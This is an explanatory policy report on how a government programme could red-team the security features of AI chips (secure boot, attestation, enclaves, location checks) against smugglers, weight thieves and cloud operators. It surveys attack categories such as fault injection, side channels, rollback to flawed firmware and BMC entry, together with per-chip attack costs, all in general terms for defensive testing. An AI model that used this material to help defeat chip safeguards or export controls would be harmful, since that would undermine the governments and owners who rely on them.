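# Red-teaming AI chips and their security features: what a government hardware testing programme would test

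## AI chips, their security features and what red-teaming means

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre processor for training and running AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, such as the H100. These chips have security features that control what software may run on them, let a remote party verify the chip's identity and hide data from whoever operates the machine. Chipmakers added most of these features for commercial customers. Governments now also want to use them, along with newer features such as location checks, to enforce export controls and protect valuable AI models from theft. Hardware red-teaming, in which authorised testers try to defeat the features as a real attacker would, is one way to find out whether they are secure enough for these uses.

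### Inside an eight-GPU server

Data centres install these chips in groups. A common unit is Nvidia's DGX H100, a server that weighs up to 130 kg and draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Nvidia's parts list includes eight H100 GPUs, two Intel host processors, two terabytes of ordinary memory, a set of network cards and a separate port for remote management. Switch chips carry data between the GPUs.

Each GPU has thousands of compute cores that do the arithmetic. The 80 gigabytes of fast memory beside them in the same package store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) while it runs. Code and data must be unencrypted in this memory while the GPU works on them, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100's protections by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University. To read them directly, an attacker would have to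 open the package, which is difficult and quite likely to ruin the chip.

The GPU also contains small control processors that customers never program. Gu and colleagues describe three that matter for security. The Foundation Security Processor starts early and checks the signatures on code that the host computer sends. The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and agrees encryption keys with the host. The Secure Processor, or SEC2, appears to guard the chip's identity key and to sign reports on the chip's state. All three run firmware, which is low-level software that the maker can usually update after sale.

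An AI server has firmware in many parts besides its GPUs. The component lists in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026, have 26 entries, and only seven are for the tray that holds the GPUs. The others include the host's start-up code, power supplies, storage drives and network adapters. At least eight companies other than Nvidia make some of these parts. Anyone testing "the chip" therefore has to decide early how much of the server to include, because an attacker could start from any part of it.

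The host processors run the operating system and the GPU driver, the program that passes work from applications to the GPUs. The driver runs outside the GPU but helps protect it by negotiating the keys that encrypt traffic between the two. When a customer turns on the H100's protected mode, the driver must run inside a protected virtual machine, an isolated software-based computer that relies on security technology from Intel or AMD. Gu and colleagues note that anyone who breaks into that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, without having to attack Nvidia's chip itself.

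The server also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board with its own network port. Administrators use it to read logs, open a remote console or cut the power, and it keeps working when the server itself is shut down. The NSA and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, warned in a joint notice (NSA, 2023) that intruders could use a BMC to disable other security features, including the check on the host's start-up code, and that operators often neglect to defend it.

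### What the features should guarantee

Secure boot is a start-up sequence in which the chip checks that each piece of code has a valid signature before running it. The checks begin at the root of trust, a small, unchangeable part of the chip that holds its keys. Secure boot guarantees that only code the maker has approved will run, but old versions with known vulnerabilities still have valid signatures, so the chip must also refuse outdated versions.

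A device key gives each chip an identity that nobody can copy to another chip. Nvidia burns a unique key into tiny fuses in each H100 during manufacture, and according to Gu and colleagues, only the SEC2 processor can access it.

Attestation relies on that key. The chip signs a report of its identity and the code it is running, and a remote verifier checks the signature. The verifier should then be able to trust the report even though it passed through a machine someone else controls.

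A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a protected region of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing the code and data inside it. Running workloads inside enclaves is called confidential computing, and its selling point is that customers don't have to trust the cloud company with their code and data. It doesn't guarantee that the work will finish, because the operator can always switch the machine off.

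A debug lock should keep a chip's test ports shut to everyone who handles the chip after it leaves the factory. Engineers use these ports during development and manufacture, and they can allow someone to inspect and change the chip's internals.

Location checks are the newest and least settled of these features. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a version in which servers in known places send each chip a short message and time the reply. Signals travel at a limited speed, so a quick reply shows that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. That can be enough to show that a chip is not in China, without revealing exactly where it is.

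The security features depend on one another. A prompt reply to a location check is little evidence of where a chip is if the owner has copied the chip's key into another device. An attestation report is no more reliable than the chip's secure boot, because false firmware could produce a false report. A tester who breaks one feature should therefore check immediately which others can no longer be trusted.

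### Three uses that matter to governments

Export control is the most immediate. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but its officials have had no reliable way to know who holds a chip after it leaves the country. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A reliable location check would make this kind of smuggling much harder. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress in November 2026, would require some mechanism of this kind.

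If such a check failed unnoticed, it would harm the exporting country and its allies by giving a rival computing power they believed they had withheld. The loss could be larger than under today's controls if a government had followed CNAS's proposal to exempt chips with approved security features from new restrictions, because it would have loosened its rules in reliance on a feature that did not work. A check can also harm an honest owner by wrongly flagging a chip that never moved.

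Protecting model weights is a different problem, because the person relying on the chip is often a customer of the data centre. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes frontier weights as the product of investments worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and as easy for adversaries to use once stolen. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information that ran until the end of February, lists weight theft among the attacks of concern, and the research programme behind it covers secure boot, attestation and confidential computing. When an enclave fails, the developer loses its investment and its customers may lose private data. The public may also be harmed, because the thief can run a capable model without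 the developer's safeguards.

Verification between parties who distrust each other is the most speculative use. Two states or companies might agree to limit how they train or deploy AI, and each would want proof that the other was complying. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a rule against deploying undeclared models. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues consider chips that report how much computation a training run used, or which other chips took part. They argue that credible reports would ease the suspicion that drives rivals to race.

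A forged report would hurt the side that kept the agreement, because that side would hold back while its rival went ahead. If the reporting mechanism leaks, it reveals the inspected side's trade or military secrets, and a state that feared this would probably refuse to sign. A test for this use therefore has to look for leaks as well as forgeries.

The likely attacker also differs between these uses. In export control, it is the chip's owner, who has years of private access to the hardware. When the aim is to prevent weight theft, it may be an intruder, an employee or the data-centre operator, and the owner of the weights wants the protection to hold.

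### What red-teaming is, and what it is not

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the term "red-teaming" from military war games through computer security to AI. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a red team as a group "authorized and organized to emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". A hardware red team likewise has permission, unlike criminals, and it imitates a particular adversary, which most other kinds of testing do not do.

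The difference is easiest to see on a single claim, for instance that a GPU runs only firmware with Nvidia's signature.

In conformity testing, a laboratory compares the product with a written list of requirements. The laboratory would check that the chip uses an approved signature method with a long enough key, and that it rejects a test file with a bad signature. Such testing is repeatable and fairly cheap, and different laboratories have a fair chance of reaching the same answer, but it covers only what the list's writers thought of.

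Formal verification is mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. An engineer might prove that no possible input leads the boot code to run an unsigned file. No amount of trial and error can match that, but the proof concerns a model of the chip. If the model assumes that the processor always executes its instructions correctly, the proof has no bearing on an attacker who disturbs the power supply for an instant so that the processor skips the check. (Security engineers call this fault injection.)

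Ordinary bug-fixing starts from a known defect. For example, someone reports that a malformed file crashes the firmware, and the maker fixes the bug and releases an update. This work is necessary and never-ending, but it doesn't require anyone to ask whether a smuggler could have used the bug or whether similar bugs remain.

A red team starts from the attacker's goal of running unapproved code, and may use any route within the agreed rules. It might load an old signed firmware version with a known flaw, induce a fault through the power supply, or get in through the baseboard management controller (BMC). A working attack proves that the chip is vulnerable when running that firmware. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that the chip is secure, and its strength depends on who tried, for how long and with what equipment. Red-teaming works best combined with other methods. Conformity testing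 and proof can catch simple errors before expensive specialists arrive, and the bugs those specialists find then have to be fixed.

The phrase has a second meaning, which causes confusion. NIST's *artificial intelligence red-teaming* entry defines a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often together with its developers. In practice this tends to mean feeding a model hostile or unusual prompts to see whether it will produce something harmful. This tests the model, regardless of which chip it runs on. The term is also used loosely within AI. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it "often misleading" to apply the word to all kinds of AI testing and evaluation.

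Nvidia has teams of both sorts. It says its AI Red Team limits its assessments to machine-learning systems to avoid straying into other areas. A separate Offensive Security Research team attacks infrastructure. That team's paper, *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, reports 18 vulnerabilities in data-centre BMC firmware and nine working exploits. The split extends beyond Nvidia. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review of the red-teaming literature in which no paper recorded a conventional cyber red team exploiting an AI component. A ministry that wants chips attacked but advertises for "AI red-teaming" will probably hear from experts on prompts, so the contract should name the hardware and the feature to be tested.

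### How little outsiders have tested

Grunewald and Brass Gershovich based their IAPS report on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They judge today's AI hardware "likely poorly defended" against side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets such as encryption keys from a chip's power use, electromagnetic emissions or other unintended signals. This judgement is expert opinion, not the result of measurements across a range of chips. They add that independent researchers find the hardware difficult to study because the designs are proprietary, a claim that is easier to check.

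Gu and colleagues studied the protected mode of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's published overviews show the security processors mostly as boxes in diagrams, and the patents give more detail but in legal language broad enough to cover many possible designs. Most of the relevant software is closed. The new protections also sit on top of older components, so data moves between host and GPU by several routes with different safeguards. The researchers had to work out what each part did by altering Nvidia's open-source driver, watching the traffic and comparing the results with the patents. Even then, they could not establish which processor performs attestation. Nvidia staff said in a talk that it was the Foundation Security Processor, but the patents describe SEC2 doing it. The researchers' server had eight H100s, but its protected mode did not support several GPUs together, so they tested with one.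 They still found security problems, which they reported to Nvidia.

Gu and colleagues cite other studies of Nvidia GPUs that exploit electromagnetic emissions, shared caches and weak isolation between users. Most of these attacks assume that the attacker and victim share a GPU. The studies are therefore relevant to cloud customers, but are of little use to an export-control official concerned about what an owner with a laboratory could do. The recent papers they list on the H100's protected mode are mainly about making it faster.

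CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) had already warned that commercial versions of these features do not typically withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that governments should test them substantially before relying on them in places such as China. It suggested starting with a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in chips already on sale. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, disputes that they may be infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he says Nvidia's representatives privately agreed that the company could build the tracking mechanism. Even if it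 can, the mechanism remains untested and may not withstand a determined smuggler.

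## Stating what each feature must withstand, and from whom

A security claim that a red team can test specifies the asset, the guarantee, the attacker and the time the attacker has. "The device key is secure" is too vague to test, because no result would clearly prove it wrong. For the device key, the asset is the private key a chip uses to sign its reports, and the guarantee is that nobody can read it out. The attacker might be a company that has bought 100 chips, can ruin most of them while learning, and has a year to extract a key. The claim is false if the red team extracts a single key under those conditions.

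Written out for three different attackers, such claims might look like this:

- An owner with 100 chips and a year cannot extract a device identity key from any of them.
- A cloud operator who controls a server's host software, management controller and internal connections cannot, within 90 days, read the weights of a model that a customer runs on its GPUs in protected mode.
- Ten outside hackers with $1 million, six months and one employee's stolen password cannot make a GPU run firmware that lacks its maker's signature.

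The numbers are examples, and a government would choose its own to suit its purpose. If it could tolerate a few stray chips, it might replace "any of them" with "more than five of them", and the testers would then have to show they could repeat the attack.

The second claim could be false for one product and true for the next. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that in eight-GPU servers of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted even in protected mode. The newer Blackwell generation encrypts this data. A claim should therefore name the chip model, operating mode and firmware version.

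A feature's security claims should also cover attacks on the chip's honest owner. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes small circuits that stop a chip from working unless it holds a valid licence. Its security goals include preventing anyone from using those circuits to block legitimate work or secretly copy data. Any feature that can disable a chip needs a similar claim, because an attacker who can trigger it could shut down an honest owner's chips at will.

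### How the attacker changes with the use

Someone who wants to steal model weights usually starts outside the building or network, or inside it with limited permissions. This attacker has to get in and out unnoticed, which guards, cameras and access logs make harder, but needs to succeed only once.

An enclave must withstand the cloud operator, who already has the machine. Gu and colleagues write that, under the assumptions of the H100's protected mode, this attacker can take over the host's operating system, replace the GPU's firmware, reassign the GPU to a different virtual machine or unplug it. Most operators would also lose customers if they were caught attacking it.

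In export control the attacker owns the chip, so the guards and locked doors around it protect the attacker, who can also hire a laboratory and buy more chips to practise on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) divides these adversaries into well-funded entities linked to a state, companies that buy through shell companies or other intermediaries, and firms that exist mainly to broker forbidden sales. A broker may have no technical skill but could still use a method that someone else had developed and packaged.

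Vendors designed their protections to withstand attacks by the cloud operator. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Nvidia's protected mode should resist software attacks, attempts to load outdated software, replayed data, attacks on the encryption and "basic physical attacks". These physical attacks include interposers, small circuits placed between two components to observe or alter the signals between them. "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope.

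This trade-off is sensible for most cloud customers. A commercial operator has little reason to cut open its own GPUs, and a customer whose service stops will notice and can go elsewhere. But the trade-off leaves out much of what a chip's owner could do to evade export controls, so Nvidia's product could meet its specification and still fail as an export control. For example, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) warns that an adversary with physical access might be able to extract a chip's key, which would make its replies to location checks worthless. The paper proposes identifying each chip by its distinctive physical characteristics instead.

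The exclusion of denial of service also matters, because a smuggler doesn't need to forge a reply to a location check if nothing happens when the chip doesn't reply. The claim has to specify a consequence, for instance that the chip stops working after 30 days without a valid reply. Testers should then try to keep the chip running without one.

### Standard tiers of attacker

Officials would struggle to compare results if every claim described its attacker from scratch. Several groups have published standard tiers of attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024), from the American research organisation RAND, defines five "operational capacity" (OC) categories, each describing the resources behind a single operation.

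| Category | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker trying their luck |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal group, industrial spy or disgruntled employee |
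| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public | Years | Up to $1 billion | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

RAND matched these categories with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each providing the protection needed against the category with the same number. An SL3 system should probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Confidential computing first appears at SL4. SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim the system would stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 RAND judged even that to be out of reach.

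The experts RAND consulted largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A claim that a feature withstands OC2 attackers therefore rests on a fairly settled view of what they can do, whereas the same claim about OC5 is closer to a guess.

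The scale is still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the theft of research know-how. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) takes OC5 as its main adversary and sets out what an AI company would need to resist it by 2028 or 2029. The standard is a draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit with participants from AI companies, government and data-centre operators. The task force acknowledges on its website that today's best practice falls short of SL5.

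The draft requires the chips themselves to have a root of trust, memory that the chip can block the host from accessing without relying on host software, encrypted links between chips, and checks that only authorised code runs. It also requires tamper protection wherever confidential data is unencrypted, including the compute cores and the part that stores the keys. Thiergart and colleagues note that current products have gaps. For example, Blackwell's memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the host processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery, which is closer to conformity testing than to red-teaming. The tests would confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

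Both RAND's scale and the SL5 draft suit theft better than export control. The outsiders in RAND's OC1 to OC3 categories start with no access to the target organisation. A chip's owner may have only an OC2 budget of $10,000 but has physical access from the first day, which a much richer team of thieves might need months to gain. The SL5 draft places the chips in guarded buildings with controlled entrances, and a chip that is safe enough there may be unsafe in a smuggler's workshop. For export control, the claim should state resources and access separately ("an OC3 budget and an owner's access"), much as certification laboratories do when they score an attack.

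In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) sorts attackers into tiers, assuming they already possess the chip. The first tier is commercial actors who want to avoid licensing costs or reporting rules. They mostly attack the logic, by exploiting weak secure boot or flaws in licence-checking code, or by disguising workloads to look harmless. Ansari thinks existing techniques can in principle deal with them, but quotes an earlier RAND report warning that the H100's features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

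Well-resourced non-state groups make up the second tier. They could use equipment that anyone can buy to recover a key through a side channel or get past a licence check by fault injection. Ansari expects them to do this selectively, not on an industrial scale. States, in the third tier, have laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with a focused beam of ions. States might also insert a hidden flaw during design or manufacture, which would then appear in an entire production run. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain attack the more serious danger.

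These labels still need numbers, because one label can cover attackers with very different budgets. The main adversary in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* is a clandestine non-state project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips. It would fall into Ansari's second tier but have the budget of RAND's OC5. Testing against "non-state actors" with $200,000 of equipment would show little about whether a chip could withstand that project.

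### Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing

Ansari uses the tiers to argue for a modest standard. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it. Tamper evidence lets an inspector notice quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, but doesn't prevent it.

The argument is that states can defeat the physical protection of a single chip, so a promise to stop them would probably be false. But they would have to probe or edit chips one at a time, and doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive even for them. The protection therefore only has to make evasion more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups, and ensure that a state leaves traces. Inspectors might find these traces on the chip's surface, in a cross-section under a microscope, or as discrepancies in a register of chips. Ansari compares this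 with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which aim to reveal cheating rather than make it physically impossible.

Tamper evidence is also closer to being ready. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that a best-effort enclosure for AI chips could be ready in one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work to adapt existing methods. It treats defence against a state that attacks openly as a possible separate project, and says governments with classified knowledge may be better placed to judge whether that is feasible.

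Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone looks for it, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls for random inspections wherever chips are tamper-evident but not tamper-proof. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how inspectors could arrive at short notice, pick chips at random by their identity numbers and examine them, perhaps with video surveillance between visits.

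Inspectors would need to examine a manageable number of chips. If an owner has secretly altered 1% of 10,000 chips, inspectors who examine about 300 at random have a 95% chance of picking at least one altered chip. If they recognise only half of the altered chips they examine, they need a sample of about 600 for the same chance of detecting one. Red-teamers can measure that recognition rate by altering some chips as neatly as they can, mixing them with untouched ones and asking inspectors to identify them.

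But random sampling works only if inspectors know where the chips are and the owner lets them in. A treaty could provide for both, but smugglers would not reveal where their chips are or admit inspectors, so signs of tampering would not deter them. CNAS supported tamper evidence only if occasional inspections were possible, and it distinguished covertly adversarial settings from openly adversarial ones. In an openly adversarial setting, a government that no longer cares about being caught can break the seals.

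Tamper evidence also reveals an attack only after it has happened. An inspector who finds a broken seal in June cannot recover model weights that someone copied in March. Some attacks may leave no mark, such as one that exploits a firmware flaw and then restores the original code. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), nobody had yet shown how to fit tamper evidence to cutting-edge accelerators affordably and at scale, and there was little evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice.

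A tamper-responding enclosure would respond to tampering without waiting for an inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which sensors around the chip detect an intrusion and erase its secret keys. They could also permanently disable the chip by blowing tiny fuses. But honest owners might then lose a working chip to a false alarm or a careless repair.

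Ansari's standard seems right for an agreement whose members accept inspections. It is much weaker for exports to places where inspectors cannot go. For those exports, a government should ask for tamper response and test it, including how often it raises false alarms.

### What an attack costs per chip

Ansari's argument depends on physical attacks being too expensive to repeat thousands of times. A simple formula helps to check this for any particular attack:

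**cost per chip = F/N + c + pV**

F is the one-off cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips the attacker spreads that cost over, and c is the cost of labour and parts for each chip. The last term is the chance p of ruining a chip multiplied by the chip's value V.

Suppose, for illustration, that developing the attack costs $5 million (F), labour and parts cost $500 per chip (c), the chance of breaking a chip is 3% (p), and a chip is worth $30,000 (V). An attacker with 10,000 chips would spend $500 per chip on development and $500 on labour and parts, and expect to lose $900 to breakage, for a total of $1,900. With 100 chips, the development share rises to $50,000 and the total to $51,400, which is more than the chip is worth. With 2,400 chips, the number in the Malaysian smuggling case that CNAS described, the total is about $3,500 per chip.

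Whether the attack is profitable depends on how much extra buyers would pay for an unlocked chip and how many chips the attacker can sell. If a forbidden buyer would pay $10,000 extra per chip, the attacker breaks even at about 580 chips, so the attack could be very profitable for a large reseller but lose money for a small one.

As N grows, the development cost per chip approaches zero and the total approaches c + pV, here $1,400. Making an attack harder to develop therefore gives little protection against someone smuggling many chips, so the defender has to raise the cost of repeating it. If each chip took $10,000 of skilled work and 30% of the chips broke, an attacker would pay at least $19,000 per chip at any scale. Ansari's view that physical attacks do not scale implies that c and p are high. Testers can measure both by recording the hours, materials and broken chips for each successful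 attack.

N can also exceed the number of chips one attacker holds, because a specialist firm could develop the method once and sell it to many brokers. N is then the total number of chips that anyone treats with it. For a state, part of F may already be paid. RAND points out that states maintain and reuse attack capabilities, so one more operation costs them far less than full development. If F were already spent, even the owner of 100 chips in the example would pay only $1,400 per chip.

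Reusable attacks, which work cheaply on every chip of a model once developed, therefore belong at the front of a test plan. Exploiting a firmware flaw with a downloaded file has a c of a few dollars and a p close to zero. Even if the flaw cost $5 million to find, the attack would cost about $500 per chip across 10,000 chips, and less per chip across more. Per-chip attacks, which an attacker must repeat for each chip, can usually wait if the aim is export control.

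Tests of expensive attacks on single chips shouldn't be put off indefinitely, because such an attack can lead to one that works on many chips. A laboratory that opens one chip at great expense may find a secret that all chips of that model share, or read out start-up code that contains a flaw. Testers need to do enough of these tests early to learn whether they yield anything reusable.

Someone stealing model weights needs to extract them only once, so N is 1 and the illustrative attack costs just over $5 million, far less than the hundreds of millions of dollars that IAPS says developers invest in frontier weights. An attack that an export-control official could reasonably set aside because it is expensive per chip may therefore be a top priority for whoever tests the enclaves.

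The formula also suggests a better claim for export control than one about a single key: an owner of 10,000 chips cannot unlock them for less than $10,000 each, including development. Testers could refute this claim without unlocking all 10,000 chips. They would need a working method, an honest account of its development cost, and perhaps a few dozen trials to estimate c and p.

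## Who does the testing, and under what authority

Estimating the cost of an attack requires people who can carry it out. A government could use its own laboratory, license a commercial one, have the chip's maker work with outsiders, or invite hackers to compete for prizes. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each option would work for testing AI chips.

| Arrangement | Skill | Independence | Access to secrets | Speed | Cost to the government |
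|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | High, with some methods nobody else has | From the vendor, though not from the government | Classified methods, and design files if the vendor agrees | Slow to build, then months per test | High, mostly fixed |
| Licensed commercial laboratory | High on known kinds of attack | Weak if the vendor chooses and pays | Design files under contract | Months | Moderate, or low if the vendor pays |
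| Joint vendor and outside team | High, with the designers on hand | Partial | The fullest | Months, with quick repairs | Low if a large customer does the work |
| Open contest | Broad but uneven | High | Little | Weeks to months once set up | Low, and mostly for results |

Most of these differences arise because the people who know a chip best work for its maker, so independent testers have to spend time working out what its engineers already know.

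### Government laboratories

Several US institutions could test AI chips by attacking them. The NSA has deep experience of breaking into hardware. The Energy Department's Sandia laboratory designs electronics for nuclear weapons and seals for arms-control inspectors. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model-weight theft, proposes new, permanent testbeds where specialists would try to break into AI hardware and measure its side channels. Nevo would give the job to CISA or to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models.

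The choice between these agencies matters because the NSA has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so a flaw in a chip sold around the world could be more useful to the agency unfixed. CISA and CAISI don't have that problem, and a vendor would probably be more willing to give them its design files. But they would have to hire or borrow specialists in attacking chips, who are scarce.

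Secrecy also limits what a government laboratory can pass on. Nevo notes that the US government has declined to share some of its anti-tamper technology, and wants agencies to license or release more of it. Otherwise, a laboratory might tell a vendor that its enclosure had failed but be unable to explain how to build a better one.

Nevo's proposal also includes quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The attackers would use undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion, deception of staff and insiders' credentials. These exercises would show whether a state could steal a model from a working data centre. They are less suited to measuring what a chip can withstand, because a team that can trick an employee into handing over a password has no reason to spend months attacking the chip.

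The Clipper chip shows that a government review can be correct and still miss an important flaw. The NSA designed Clipper in the early 1990s to encrypt telephone calls while letting officials with legal authority recover the keys. The cipher was classified, so in 1993 the government gave a small panel of outside cryptographers access to its design. They found no significant weakness in the cipher.

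A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the protocol around the cipher. Each device sent a block of data from which officials could recover the key, and the receiving device would not decrypt the call unless the block's checksum was valid. The checksum was so short that a user could try random blocks until one passed, and then use the NSA's strong encryption without officials being able to recover the key.

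Blaze did this with sample hardware and no access to the secret cipher. The panel had asked whether an eavesdropper could break the encryption, but the government also needed to prevent users from bypassing the system. Export control has the same problem, since the person holding the chip has the most reason to defeat a location check. A review that covers only the check's cryptography could repeat the panel's mistake.

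### Commercial laboratories and who pays them

Commercial laboratories already attack smart cards and other secure chips under licence from certification schemes. They have the equipment and trained staff, and can start sooner than a new government testbed. But when vendors choose and pay the laboratory, one that finds too many flaws may lose customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. In January 2026 it stopped presuming it would refuse licences to export chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau, and began considering applications case by case. One condition, set out in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), is that an independent laboratory review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

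The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. No company based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, may control it. The laboratory can test a representative sample of its own choosing from each batch.

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that this testing would verify a product's "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to confirm only the "technical capabilities and functions" in the exporter's application. The rule names processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links between chips. A shipment could meet all of these even if anyone could bypass the chips' secure boot. Routing chips through a laboratory also serves a fiscal purpose. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing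 Export Control Landscape* (2026), it allows the United States to apply a 25% tariff to chips that would otherwise go straight from Taiwan to China.

Even so, the rule is a useful template, because it makes the laboratory's independence and its right to choose samples conditions of export. BIS issued it as a final rule with no prior comment period, which the Export Control Reform Act allows. BIS could probably add a security test the same way, without waiting for Congress, for any chip that needs a licence. A red team wouldn't need to examine every shipment, though, because a design flaw is present in every chip of a model. One thorough attack on each model and major firmware version would reveal more than a quick look at each batch.

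Britain tried a different arrangement, in which the vendor paid for the testing and the government supervised it. Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, funded the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) to look for weaknesses in the products it sold to British networks. The centre's British staff held security clearances and had access to Huawei's source code. An oversight board led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published annual reports and had auditors check that Huawei's headquarters was not directing the work.

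The board's reports were harsh, which shows that vendor funding doesn't have to lead to favourable findings. Its 2019 report offered only limited assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were manageable. It described serious and persistent faults, which British officials blamed on poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

The centre also could not reliably show that the source code it inspected was the code running in the networks, because building that source code did not reproduce the software that Huawei shipped. Without that link, a clean review of the source code is little evidence that the product is sound. A programme for AI chips should therefore require the vendor to show, before any code review starts, how to build the exact firmware found on commercially bought chips from the source files.

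HCSEC had little power to make Huawei fix the problems it found. The board reported the same underlying engineering problems year after year while Huawei promised improvements. The government decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from Britain's 5G networks, but the immediate reason was that new US sanctions had made the company's chip supply uncertain. A testing programme needs an agreed consequence for a bad result, such as a refused licence, or its reports may have as little effect.

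### The vendor and an outsider together

In 2023, Google and Intel reviewed Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), one of the technologies that create the protected virtual machines an H100's driver needs in protected mode. Google's security engineers examined the source code and questioned Intel's designers. The review found vulnerabilities that Intel fixed before releasing the finished product, and Google published an account of the work.

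A later review of TDX 1.5, which added new functions, found further vulnerabilities. One was in the new function that moves a running virtual machine from one server to another, so the first review could not have caught it. A government that relies on a feature therefore has to pay for new tests when the feature changes.

Google rents out machines that use TDX and its customers would blame it for a breach, so it had good reason to look hard for flaws. But its interests only partly overlap with a government's. A cloud company wants to know whether a malicious operator or another customer can get into a protected machine. It has much less reason to study what a smuggler with a workshop could do to a processor. In a joint review for export control, the government would have to write the security claims to be tested and send at least one tester to attack the chip as its owner could.

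The government must also decide who can publish. If the vendor can veto the report, foreign governments and Congress will trust it less, and the outsiders may be unable to discuss their most important result. A fairer contract would let the vendor correct errors and delay the release of details while it makes repairs, but would leave the conclusions to the outsiders.

### Open contests

In 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a bug bounty called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). It invited security researchers to attack prototype processors with hardware designed to block common software attacks, and paid for valid findings. The researchers worked remotely on versions of the processors running on reconfigurable chips in a commercial cloud. They found serious vulnerabilities, including some in how the hardware, firmware and operating system worked together.

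DARPA ran its FETT contest remotely, which let it admit many people without sending anyone a circuit board but ruled out attacks that require touching the chip. A similar contest would therefore suit the firmware and enclaves of AI chips, which can be attacked with a file or a sequence of commands. CNAS has suggested a public prize for finding flaws in chips already on sale. That prize could also cover physical attacks if the organisers lent hardware to a few finalists.

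Contests are also limited because participants choose what to attack, and they tend to choose what they already know and what seems likely to win a prize. If nobody claims a prize for extracting a device key, the key may be safe, or the prize may have been too small to justify a year's work on expensive equipment. Organisers should record how many hours participants spend on each target, so that officials can tell a feature that withstood sustained attack from one that everybody ignored.

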